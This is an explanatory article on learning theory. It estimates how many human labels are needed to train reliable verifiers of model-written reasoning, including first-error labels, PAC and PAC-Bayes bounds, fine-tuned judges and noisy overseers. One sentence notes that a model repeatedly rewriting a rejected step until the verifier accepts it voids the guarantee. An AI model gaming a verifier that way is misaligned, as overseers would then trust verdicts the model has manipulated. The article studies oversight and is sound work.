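# How Many Human Labels It Takes to Verify Model-Written Reasoning When the Labels Contain Errors

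## Solutions, labels and three different counts

Language models write long, step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science. A verifier is a program, usually a trained model, that reads such a solution and accepts or rejects it. Developers train verifiers on examples that people have judged, and people are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. It is therefore useful to know how many human judgements it takes to train a reliable verifier. This question belongs to learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates the amount of data a learner gets to how well it does on new data. The answer depends on whether people judge whole solutions or single steps, how often they err, and how the judgements are counted.

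Take a small case. The problem is to show that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 whenever n is an odd whole number, and a model writes:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is a multiple of 4.
3. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product, being even, is also a multiple of 6.
4. Any number that is a multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24.
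5. So n³ − n is a multiple of 24.

Step 4 is false because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24, although the claim is true. A sound proof would use the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. Since 8 and 3 share no factor other than 1, a number divisible by both is divisible by 24. Testing the claim on n = 3, 5 and 7 gives 24, 120 and 336, which are all multiples of 24, so these tests don't reveal the error in step 4.

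A step here is one inference, which a reader judges given the problem and the earlier steps. The overseer is the person or group whose judgements serve as labels. An overseer who has read this proof can record the verdict in any of three forms.

| Kind of label | What the overseer writes for this proof | Possible values for T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution label | reject | 2 |
| Step labels | valid, valid, valid, faulty, and a fifth entry that depends on convention | 2 for each step |
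| First-error label | 4 | T + 1 (a position, or "none") |

A learner given only "reject" cannot tell whether the factoring in step 1 or the arithmetic in step 4 was wrong. "Accept" is more informative because it means every step is valid. Step 5 follows from step 4, but step 4 is false, so one careful overseer will mark step 5 valid and another will mark it faulty. The first-error label avoids this problem because it marks the first three steps as valid and the fourth as faulty, and leaves the fifth unjudged. Step labels determine the first-error label, and the first-error label determines the whole-solution label, but the reverse is not true. The "4" in the table is one label, but the overseer had to make four judgements to arrive at it, so a number of labels means little until one knows which kind they are.

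### Where answer keys and proof checkers stop

When a problem has a short final answer, a developer can often check it against an answer key without human reviewers. This method doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare, and it accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, like the reasoning above. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, also contrasts such proofs with short-answer mathematics, because without expert review it is hard to establish whether they are correct.

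The alternative to human labelling is a formal proof checker. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument, so if a solution exists in Lean, nobody needs to label its steps by hand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub, with claimed progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company added Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more as it obtained them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 percent. If that is a share of the 372 problems, about 156 had a certificate and about 216 did not. People at OpenAI had helped to formalise the proofs for an earlier batch of only ten results, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical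 computer science*.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which make up more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

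A Lean certificate does not quite settle the matter either. Lean checks the formal proof of a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians had been asking about. Leech and colleagues pointed out that, four days after the release, nobody had done so for the October results. The written argument can also differ from the formal one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean formalisation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts how a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but not the one in the paper. As with the proof about 24, the claim may well be right, but a reader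 still has to judge whether the written steps support it.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) argues for training verifiers for ordinary language because language models are not good enough to solve complex problems formally, and because formalising even an informal problem statement can be hard. The October release has made much of the first argument out of date. The second still has force, because nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Much reasoning, such as reasoning about a contract or a diagnosis, also has no agreed formal language.

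### The terms, in words and in symbols

A verifier, as Balcan and colleagues define it, checks whether the latest step of a solution follows legitimately from the problem and the steps before it, and outputs yes or no. To judge a complete solution, one runs the verifier on step 1, then on steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end. The verifier accepts the solution if every output is yes. Otherwise it rejects the solution, and the position of the first no marks the first faulty step. On the proof about 24, a good verifier outputs yes for the first three steps and no for the fourth. Its output at step 5 doesn't matter, because the definition allows any output after a fault.

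The verifier class H is the set of all verifiers that training could return, for example all settings of a network's weights or all checklists that fit on one page. The basic theory makes the strong assumption that H contains a verifier h* that is always right. No one-page checklist can judge research mathematics perfectly, for instance. When H contains no perfect verifier, the most we can ask of training is a verifier nearly as good as the best one in H.

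On a correct solution, the verifier makes a mistake if it says no to any step. On a faulty solution, it must say yes to every step before the fault and no at the fault, so a verifier that rejected the proof about 24 at step 2 would be wrong, even though rejection is the right verdict. The error rate ε (epsilon) is the share of new solutions on which a verifier is allowed to make either kind of mistake. Because ε is a share of solutions rather than steps, it is harder to meet when solutions are long. If a verifier errs independently on each of 20 valid steps, it can err on only about one step in 390 to get 95 percent of such solutions right.

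Soundness means not accepting faulty solutions, and completeness means not rejecting correct ones. A low ε guarantees neither. For example, if 5 percent of a model's solutions are faulty, a verifier that accepts every solution errs on exactly 5 percent of them and meets a target of ε = 0.05, but it catches no faults. It therefore matters which solutions people label, and a target for ε is of little use without knowing how common faulty solutions are.

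The failure probability δ (delta) is the chance that training misses its target because the labelled solutions were unrepresentative. The noise rate η (eta) is the probability that a label is wrong, independently of the other labels. Balcan and colleagues effectively set η to zero by assuming that a perfect verifier labels every training example. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that human overseers cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation, and it lists the size of the remaining errors as an open question. Some of those errors are systematic, in that overseers repeat them on the same kind of step, and η does not describe these.

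Let x₀ be the problem, x₁, …, x_T the steps, and D the probability distribution from which problems and solutions are drawn.

- A verifier is a function h with h(x₀, x₁, …, x_t) = yes or no for each t up to T.
- Its error is err(h) = the probability, for a solution drawn from D, that h disagrees with h* at or before the first faulty step (anywhere, if there is none). The target is err(h) ≤ ε.
- Its soundness error is s = Pr[h accepts, given that the solution is faulty], and its completeness error is c = Pr[h rejects, given that the solution is correct].
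- If a share p of solutions is faulty, then p·s + (1 − p)·c ≤ err(h). The two sides differ by the cases in which h rejects a faulty solution at the wrong step.
- For a single label, η = Pr[recorded label ≠ true label].

With p = 0.05, s = 1 and c = 0 the fourth line gives 0.05, which is the verifier that accepts everything.

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", relates ε and δ to a number of examples. An overseer labels m solutions drawn at random from D, and a training procedure uses the labels to pick a verifier h from H. The verifier is approximately correct if err(h) ≤ ε. It is probably approximately correct if this holds for at least a share 1 − δ of the samples that could have been drawn, or Pr[err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the smallest m that guarantees this for every D and for whichever member of H is correct. Here ε limits the verifier's error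 rate on new solutions, while δ limits the chance that the training sample, which the developer draws once, produces a verifier with a higher error rate. Because the guarantee has to hold for the worst D, a developer with an easier one may need fewer labels. The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same D. It no longer applies when a model keeps rewriting a rejected step until the verifier accepts it, because the model is then no longer drawing from D.

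### Three counts of human work

Somebody who asks how many human labels a verifier needs may be asking about any of three numbers, and the numbers behave differently.

The learner uses training labels to pick h out of H. Their number, m, grows with the size of the class, because every extra candidate is one more chance that a bad verifier fits the sample by luck. The growth is slow, and the sample-size formula gives its exact rate. A developer needs to collect these labels once for each verifier.

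Test labels are used after training to estimate how often the chosen verifier errs on fresh solutions. The number of test labels, n, depends on how precise and how certain that estimate has to be. It doesn't depend on the size of H, because the test doesn't choose among candidates, so a test can need far fewer labels than training. The test needs its own labels because training selects a verifier that fits the training sample, and its score on that sample overstates its accuracy on fresh solutions.

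Judgements per new answer are the ones people make on each answer once the verifier is in use, or when there is no verifier. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By itself, that work does not reduce the effort of assessing the next thirty manuscripts. If q is the average number of judgements per answer and N is the number of answers, this part of the total is q × N, which has no upper limit as long as the model keeps writing.

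The total number of human labels is therefore m + n + qN, provided that all three terms count the same kind of judgement. Claims that oversight needs few labels tend to concern only one of the terms. A procedure in which a person settles a single disputed step in each answer has q = 1, but this doesn't tell us how many labels went into training the models that located the dispute. A verifier that took many training labels may still need fewer labels in total if N is large enough and people rarely need to check its verdicts.

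One reading of a solution can count twice, because the reader's notes can also serve as training labels. If Buzzard had noted the first faulty step in each manuscript, his notes could have gone into a training set. But he picked the manuscripts by subject, and a PAC guarantee requires a random draw from the solutions the verifier will work on. Labels collected as a by-product of ordinary use seldom come from such a draw.

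### A running example

The estimates use the same fixed numbers so that they can be compared. A model writes solutions of T = 20 steps, so a first-error label has 21 possible values. The verifier may err on at most 5% of new solutions (ε = 0.05), and at most 5% of training samples may lead to a verifier that exceeds that error rate (δ = 0.05). The noise rate η starts at zero.

The description length b accounts for the size of the class. It is the number of bits needed to identify one verifier in a code fixed before anyone sees the labels. If a developer could choose the code afterwards, the winning verifier could always get a one-bit name, and b would no longer reflect the size of the class. Here b = 1,000 bits. If every verifier has a name of that length, the class holds at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verifiers, a number with 302 digits. In plain text, 1,000 bits is only 125 characters, about enough for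 a one-sentence checking rule. By comparison, writing out a neural network's billion weights at 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits. The example is therefore a small verifier by any practical standard, and it is harder to say how much of a large network's nominal length counts towards b.

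## Counting labels when every label is correct

When every label is correct, a short elimination argument gives the number of training solutions needed, m. Each labelled solution may reveal a bad verifier's mistake and rule that verifier out, so m has to be large enough that probably no bad verifier remains. Balcan and colleagues use this argument to prove their Theorem 3.2, which covers first-error labels.

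We call a verifier bad if its error rate is above ε. Training may return any verifier in H that agrees with all m labels. At least one such verifier always exists, because h* agrees with them.

1. A given bad verifier agrees with the label on a randomly drawn solution with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The m solutions are independent draws, so it agrees with all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.
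3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). H has at most |H| bad verifiers, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the labels is less than |H| × (1 − ε)^m.
4. Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
5. Setting |H| × e^(−εm) equal to δ and solving for m gives m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A verifier that errs on 5 percent of solutions has a 0.6 percent chance of agreeing with 100 labels, but among a thousand such verifiers, about six would agree with all 100 on average. The term ln|H| accounts for the risk that a faulty verifier agrees with every label. It is only a logarithm because each additional label cuts the expected number of faulty verifiers that still agree by the same factor.

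Writing |H| = 2^b turns the number of verifiers into a description length:

m = (1/ε)(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

In the running example, with b = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is (693.1 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 13,900 labelled solutions. With b = 100 it is (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 1,450. Each extra bit adds ln 2 / ε, which is about 14 solutions. Raising confidence by lowering δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent adds only 78 solutions, but raising accuracy by halving ε doubles m.

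The description-length form goes back to *Occam's Razor* (1987) by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Despite its title, the paper's argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. There are few short descriptions, so a bad verifier with a short description is unlikely to agree with thousands of labels by chance. There are so many long descriptions that some bad verifier with a long one may well agree with them all.

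The number of steps T does not appear in the formula because the union bound counts verifiers, and each verifier either matches a first-error label or doesn't. Longer solutions still take more work to label. With 20 steps per solution, 13,900 labels can require up to 278,000 step judgements. The argument also assumes that training finds a verifier that agrees with every label. Nobody can try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one, and the usual methods for training networks are not guaranteed to find such a verifier.

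### Giving some verifiers a head start

The formula gives the same number of labels for every verifier in H, based on the size of the whole class. A developer who thinks some verifiers are more plausible than others can lower the number for the more plausible ones by giving each h in H a weight P(h) before seeing the labels. The weights, which statisticians call a prior, must add up to at most 1.

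The unweighted argument in effect allows each verifier an equal share of the failure probability, δ/|H|. The weighted argument allows verifier h the share δP(h). If its error rate is above some level ε_h, it agrees with all m labels with probability at most e^(−ε_h·m). Setting that equal to δP(h) gives:

ε_h = (1/m)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every verifier h that agrees with all the labels has an error rate of at most ε_h. The term ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the earlier formula, and the two are equal when every verifier has weight 1/|H|.

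Any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another supplies such weights. If the codeword for h has |h| bits, then P(h) = 2^(−|h|), and these weights never add up to more than 1. A 100-bit verifier then needs about 1,450 labels, even if H also contains verifiers with a million bits. The decoder has to know where each codeword ends, which takes a few extra bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) puts the length in front of the description, using a standard code for whole numbers. For a 1,000-bit verifier this adds 16 bits, which raises the number of labelled solutions needed by about 220.

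The weighted form is harder to budget with because it depends on the length of the winning description, which a developer learns only after training. The formula can then give an error guarantee for the labels already collected, but to plan how many labels to buy, the developer has to guess the length first.

### A long description that needs few labels

Training can need few labels even when b is large. Suppose a fixed program gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier outputs yes when the score is at least c. H contains one verifier for each cutoff c with 1,000 binary digits, so b = 1,000. The formula gives 13,900 solutions as before, but 74 are enough.

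Among cutoffs above the correct one, a higher cutoff misjudges every solution that a lower one does, and perhaps more. Labels that rule out the lowest bad cutoff above the correct one therefore rule out all the higher ones too. Likewise, labels that rule out the highest bad cutoff below the correct one rule out all the lower ones. The union bound therefore only has to cover two bad verifiers, and solving 2e^(−εm) = δ gives m = ln(40) / 0.05, which rounds up to 74.

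The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension captures this difference. It is the size d of the largest set of inputs (each a problem together with the steps so far) on which H can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For the cutoffs, d is 1, because no cutoff gives yes for a lower-scoring step and no for a higher-scoring one. Since d inputs have 2^d patterns and each pattern needs its own verifier, d is at most b. It can be far smaller, and it can be finite even when H is infinite.

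Theorem 3.3 of Balcan and colleagues gives the sample size in these terms:

m = O((1/ε)(d log T + log(1/δ)))

The O means "up to a constant factor", and the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so we can't calculate a number to compare with 13,900. Here the number of steps T does matter, because checking m solutions means running the verifier on up to mT inputs. Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns that H can produce on those inputs to (emT/d)^d. This count replaces |H| in the union bound, so the bound depends on T through a logarithm. Going from 20 steps to 400 only doubles log T. The standard bound for a learner that returns any verifier agreeing with the labels also has a factor of about ln(1/ε), which is 3 in the running example, but the theorem as stated omits it.

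There is a matching lower bound. In the worst case, every training method needs at least some constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε solutions. For example, suppose 27.2 percent of solutions are drawn uniformly from a list of 1,000, each of which depends on one doubtful step, and all verifiers agree on the rest. Suppose also that H contains a verifier for every pattern of verdicts on the 1,000 doubtful steps. Then b and d are both 1,000, and a label on one of these solutions gives no information about the others.

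After 3,600 draws, about 38 percent of the solutions on the list have not come up. The learner can only guess at those and gets half of them wrong, so its average error rate is 0.272 × 0.376 / 2, or 5.1 percent. So 3,600 labels are too few for this class and 13,900 are enough. The formula overstates the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four, and no better training method can avoid the growth with b. The term ln(1/δ)/ε is also necessary, because two verifiers may disagree on slightly more than 5 percent of solutions, and if by chance none of those solutions is drawn, the learner has to guess between the verifiers.

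A verifier that relies on a list of unrelated facts resembles the example of the 1,000 doubtful steps, and one that applies a single standard resembles the cutoff. Large networks presumably do some of both, but the VC dimension does little to show where they fall between the two. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), bounds based on it are often vacuous for language models, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful at realistic sample sizes. This is largely because the models have so many parameters.

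### What b is for a fine-tuned language model

Developers usually make a verifier by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. If they change only 10,000 parameters and store each in 8 bits, then b = 80,000 and the formula gives 1.1 million labelled solutions. Counting all the weights of a billion-parameter model at 16 bits each raises the number to 222 billion.

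Such counts include labels for things the model learned in pretraining, its earlier training on large amounts of text. A pretrained model can already do algebra and read English, so it doesn't need human labels to learn either. A better code takes the pretrained model as given and describes only the change that fine-tuning makes. This is valid as long as the pretrained model was fixed before anyone drew the labelled sample.

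Lamb and colleagues computed guarantees of this kind for judges, which are language models that classify a response to a prompt as safe or unsafe. They took five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, froze the original weights, and trained a small add-on called an adaptor for each model. They then rounded each adaptor's parameters to a few bits and measured the length of the compressed file, which also has to hold the scaling factors and random seed needed to rebuild the adaptor.

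The adaptors came from several versions of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way of fine-tuning with few parameters. Standard LoRA adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Lamb and colleagues introduced the smallest version, LoRA-GT. It can have one 2-bit parameter for each layer of a 32-layer model and a 16-bit scaling factor shared by all the layers, which makes 80 bits before small extras such as the seed.

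The table puts these lengths into the formula for the running example. It assumes that the verifier agrees with every training label.

| What the code describes | Length in bits | Labelled solutions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest LoRA-GT adaptor, 32 layers | 80 | 1,170 |
| The running example | 1,000 | 13,900 |
| 10,000 parameters at 8 bits | 80,000 | 1.1 million |
| Standard LoRA adaptor, shortest | 800,000 | 11 million |
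| Standard LoRA adaptor, longest | 28 million | 388 million |

The actual judges did not agree with every label, so Lamb and colleagues needed a bound that allows for training errors. They used one from the PAC-Bayes family, which extends the weighted argument. Let r̂ be the share of training examples that the judge gets wrong and r its true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ:

r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)) ≤ (1/m)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln((2 + √(2m))/δ)), whenever r is larger than r̂

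The left side measures how far r is from r̂. When r̂ is zero and r is small, the left side is roughly r, and the formula is close to the weighted one.

On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 labelled examples, the standard LoRA judges erred on 14 to 15 percent of test examples, but the bound guaranteed only an error rate of at most 100 percent. The LoRA-GT judges erred on 16 to 21 percent, with guaranteed maximum error rates of 17 to 23 percent. On the smallest dataset, with 792 examples, their guaranteed maximums were 19 to 24 percentage points above their test error rates. The size of the original model mattered less than the length of the adaptor.

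These experiments make it plausible that b for a fine-tuned judge can be in the hundreds, even when the model has billions of weights. They do not show that such a small change is enough to produce a good verifier of mathematical reasoning. The judges were learning to apply a new set of safety categories, which may take only a small change in models built for safety classification. Even the best judge was far from an error rate of 5 percent on this dataset. The standard LoRA judges had no guarantee but were more accurate, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that a judge is bad.

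Another way to adapt a model is to write a better prompt. A prompt chosen with the help of the labels has to be included in the description, but one chosen before the labels exist adds no bits, as Lamb and colleagues point out. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* also treats the set of possible prompts as the class and looks for more informative priors over it. A language model can supply such a prior because it assigns a probability to every text. If a language model fixed in advance can encode a 125-character checking rule at 0.8 bits per character, the rule takes 100 bits instead of 1,000, and the number of labels needed drops from 13,900 to 1,450.

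In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first bounds for language models that guaranteed anything. The bounds covered models with up to about 800 million parameters and concerned how well a model predicts text, not how well it judges. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by largely the same group, these early bounds worked only for compressed models, and the compression made the models write ungrammatical text. The later work counted words and word fragments as data points instead of whole documents and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

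### Estimating b from the training run

Compressing an adaptor gives the length of one description, but a shorter one may exist. Prequential coding (from "predictive" and "sequential") estimates the length without writing down the parameters.

Imagine that Alice has the labelled solutions and Bob has the same solutions without labels. Both have the same pretrained model and the same training procedure. Alice sends the labels one at a time. If the current model gives the correct label probability p, a good code needs −log₂ p bits for it, so a label that the model expects costs almost nothing and a surprising one costs a lot. After each label, both of them train their copies on it in the same way. By the end Bob has all the labels and, without having received a single weight, the trained model. The total cost is:

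L = the sum over i of −log₂ p(label i, given solution i and the model trained on labels 1 to i − 1)

Part of L is the bits needed to encode the labels themselves. The model's part is L minus the bits the labels would have needed had Alice and Bob used the final model from the start. On a graph of bits per label, this difference is the area under the curve and above its final level. If the curve falls in a straight line from 1 bit to zero over the first 2,000 solutions, the area is ½ × 1 × 2,000 = 1,000 bits, which is b in the running example. This hypothetical verifier stopped improving after 2,000 labels. The formula gives 13,900 because it has to hold for the least favourable class and distribution.

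Retraining after every label would take too long, so in practice people retrain after blocks of labels, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier applied prequential coding to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The labels and network together took 4,100 bits, and the network classified 99.5 percent of test images correctly. If one treats 4,100 bits as b, the formula gives 56,900 labels for an error rate of 5 percent. Training used about that many labels and reached an error rate of 0.5 percent, a gap similar to the one above.

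*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts with the number of bits needed to send the training labels, then subtracts the number the final model would need for the same number of new labels, based on its average on new examples. Others subtract the number it needs for the training labels. The results can differ greatly. Suppose a network memorises accept-or-reject labels for 1,000 solutions, and the labels came from coin tosses. Sending the labels takes about 1,000 bits. The final model needs zero bits for the training labels, so subtracting that number leaves about 1,000 bits. It still needs 1 bit per label for new coin tosses, so subtracting 1,000 bits leaves about zero.

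Donoway and colleagues want to measure how much a model has learned that carries over to new cases, and zero is the correct value for that quantity. But a sample-size bound has to count everything needed to specify the verifier, including any coincidences it memorised, so an estimate of b should use the training labels.

They also distinguish fine-tuning that draws out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If a verifier can already tell valid steps from invalid ones and only has to learn that this is what the overseer wants, a few labels may be enough. If it lacks the ability, the labels have to supply far more information. Two models with the same score before training can therefore need very different numbers of labels. The early part of the cost curve, which takes few labels to measure, can help show which kind of model one has. The theory rests on toy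 models, and the curve also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate.

How far a prequential estimate can replace b in a guarantee is a separate question. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the subtraction but calls it a non-rigorous heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference is, on average, at least as large as a particular description length of the trained network. The code that defines this length is based on how often the training procedure would produce each network if the labels were redrawn. The proof needs a condition that nobody can check directly for a real network, and it fails when the network underfits or memorises too strongly.

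The same paper derives an error guarantee, but its formula can never rule out that every test answer is wrong, because it includes a very large term for specifying which examples went into the training set and which into the test set. The remaining evidence is an experiment with 540 image-recognition networks, in which the prequential difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. This result supports using the prequential difference to compare training runs and to make a rough label budget, but it has not yet been tried on language models in this way.

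### What has to be true for the count to hold

Anyone using these formulas has to choose the code before seeing the labels. A developer can still try 1,000 training configurations and keep the best, because recording the choice takes only 10 bits, which requires about 140 more labelled solutions. A hidden dependence on the labels is harder to account for. If a public set of labelled solutions was on the web when a model was pretrained, the model may have absorbed some of the labels, in which case a description that takes the model as given is too short. Labelling fresh solutions avoids this problem.

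The count of 13,900 also holds only if H contains a perfect verifier. If the best verifier that training can find gets 1 percent of the training solutions wrong, the PAC-Bayes formula gives about 28,400 labels for a guarantee of 5 percent at b = 1,000. If that verifier gets 4 percent wrong, the same guarantee takes about 624,000 labels, because distinguishing an error rate of 4 percent from one of 5 percent requires a much larger sample. A small class keeps b low but is less likely to contain an accurate verifier. The adaptors of Lamb and colleagues show this trade-off, since the shortest ones have the best guarantees but somewhat higher error rates.

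The count holds only if new solutions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies after a change of model or prompt. The labelled solutions must also be independent draws. Problems are often scarcer than solutions, so a sample might contain ten solutions to each of 1,390 problems. If all ten attempts at a problem depend on the same difficult step, the sample provides little more information than 1,390 independent draws.

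Elimination works only if every label is correct, because one wrong label is enough to eliminate h*. If 1 percent of labels are wrong, a sample of 13,900 contains about 139 wrong labels.

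## Adding labels to make up for human error

When some labels are wrong, training can pick the verifier that disagrees with the fewest labels instead of one that agrees with them all. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved that this rule works with enough labels if mistakes are independent and every label has the same probability η of being wrong, as long as η is below one half. When η is one half, the labels are random, so no number of them is enough.

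The number of extra labels needed depends on η, but even more on whether the labeling errors are random or concentrated in one kind of step.

### Independent mistakes

A single bad verifier h, with an error rate above ε, names the same first faulty step as h* on most solutions. A wrong label on one of those solutions disagrees with both verifiers, so it doesn't affect which has fewer disagreements. Only the solutions on which they differ matter, and there a correct label favours h* while a wrong one may favour h.

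The formula and numbers below are a new calculation using the standard Chernoff bound, not a published theorem. Let r = √(η/(1 − η)), which is less than 1.

1. Give each labelled solution a score: r if the label agrees with h* but not with h, 1/r if it agrees with h but not with h*, and 1 otherwise.
2. If h has no more disagreements than h*, the score 1/r occurs at least as often as r, so the product of all m scores is at least 1.
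3. On a solution where the two verifiers differ, the label agrees with h* with probability 1 − η and with h with probability at most η. The average score there is at most (1 − η)r + η/r = 2√(η(1 − η)).
4. The verifiers differ on more than a share ε of solutions, and on all others the score is 1. The average score is therefore at most 1 − ε·g(η), where g(η) = 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)).
5. The solutions are independent, so the product averages at most (1 − ε·g(η))^m. A quantity that is never negative and has average A reaches 1 with probability at most A, so h does as well as h* with probability at most (1 − ε·g(η))^m.
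6. The union bound over all of H then works as it did for correct labels, and gives m = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ε·g(η)).

Noise therefore divides the earlier count by g(η). For the running example, with b = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05:

| Noise rate η | g(η) | Labelled solutions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 17,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 24,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 34,800 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 69,600 |
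| 0.3 | 0.083 | 166,800 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 689,000 |

To check the bound on a small case, suppose a single rival differs from h* on 5 percent of solutions, and overseers label 200 solutions with η = 0.1. By the bound, the rival does as well as h* with probability at most 1.8 percent. An exact calculation gives 0.4 percent.

The formula is also cautious because it assumes that every wrong label favours the rival. A first-error label for 20 steps has 20 wrong values. If mistakes were spread evenly over them, few would match any particular rival, and the same argument would give only 18,100 solutions at η = 0.1 and 27,300 at η = 0.3. Real mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, so the table is the safer guide. An overseer who misses the fault in step 4 of the proof about 24 will most likely write "none", and so will a verifier that misses it.

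Angluin and Laird's own proof requires many more labels. They noted that h* disagrees with a share η of the labels on average, while a bad verifier disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). Their sample has to be large enough to measure every verifier's disagreement rate to within half the difference between these rates. That takes (2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²)) ln(2|H|/δ) labels, or 871,000 in the running example at η = 0.1, which is 25 times the number in the table. Measuring the rates separately wastes labels, because a wrong label on which two verifiers agree shifts both rates equally.

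Laird soon found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises it to infinite classes of VC dimension d, for which the number of labels is of order d/(ε(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that this rate cannot be improved significantly. Since g(η) lies between (1 − 2η)²/2 and (1 − 2η)², the table agrees with this rate to within a factor of two.

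All of this assumes that H contains a perfect verifier and that mistakes are independent. Balcan and colleagues also treat the agnostic case, which requires neither. The constants in their proof give (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)), or about 557,000 labels, and halving ε now quadruples the count. The guarantee is also weaker. The chosen verifier is only guaranteed to match the recorded labels nearly as well as the best verifier in H does, and those labels include the overseers' mistakes.

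A developer needs the label error rate η to plan the budget, but not to find the verifier with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird estimate an upper limit for η from the labels themselves. They guess that η is below 1/4 and test the guess against the lowest disagreement rate of any verifier in the class H. If the guess fails, they draw a larger sample and try 3/8, then 7/16, and so on. This works because the perfect verifier h* disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong. If H has no perfect verifier, the lowest disagreement rate also includes the best verifier's own mistakes.

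Finding the verifier that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally very hard. Angluin and Laird show that it is NP-complete even for rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Ordinary network training only approximates this search.

### One label each or several votes

A developer with noisy labels can have several overseers judge the same solution and take the majority, or collect single labels on more solutions. The formula can be used to compare these two options. A majority of three independent overseers is wrong 2.8 percent of the time when η = 0.1 and 21.6 percent of the time when η = 0.3. The table assumes that wrong votes on the same solution all give the same answer.

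| Votes per solution | η = 0.1: solutions | η = 0.1: labels in total | η = 0.3: solutions | η = 0.3: labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,800 | 34,800 | 166,800 | 166,800 |
| 3 | 20,800 | 62,300 | 78,700 | 236,000 |
| 5 | 17,100 | 85,300 | 53,300 | 266,600 |

Using one label per solution works better in both cases, because a label on a new solution tests the verifiers on something new, while a second vote on the same solution mostly repeats the information from the first. Adding a third overseer only when the first two disagree narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At η = 0.1, this takes an average of 2.18 votes per solution, or 45,300 labels in total.

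Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar reached a similar conclusion in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2018). They proved that, for a fixed budget, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, as long as the annotators' quality is above a threshold. Their method also estimates each annotator's quality from how often that person disagrees with the model being trained, so it doesn't need repeated labels to do this.

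At η = 0.1, collecting three votes per solution becomes cheaper than using single labels once obtaining a solution costs about as much as two labels. A language model can write another solution for almost nothing, but solutions to the same problem are not independent samples, and a new problem may take an expert hours to write. Someone with only 25,000 suitable solutions can reach the target with three votes each but not with single labels.

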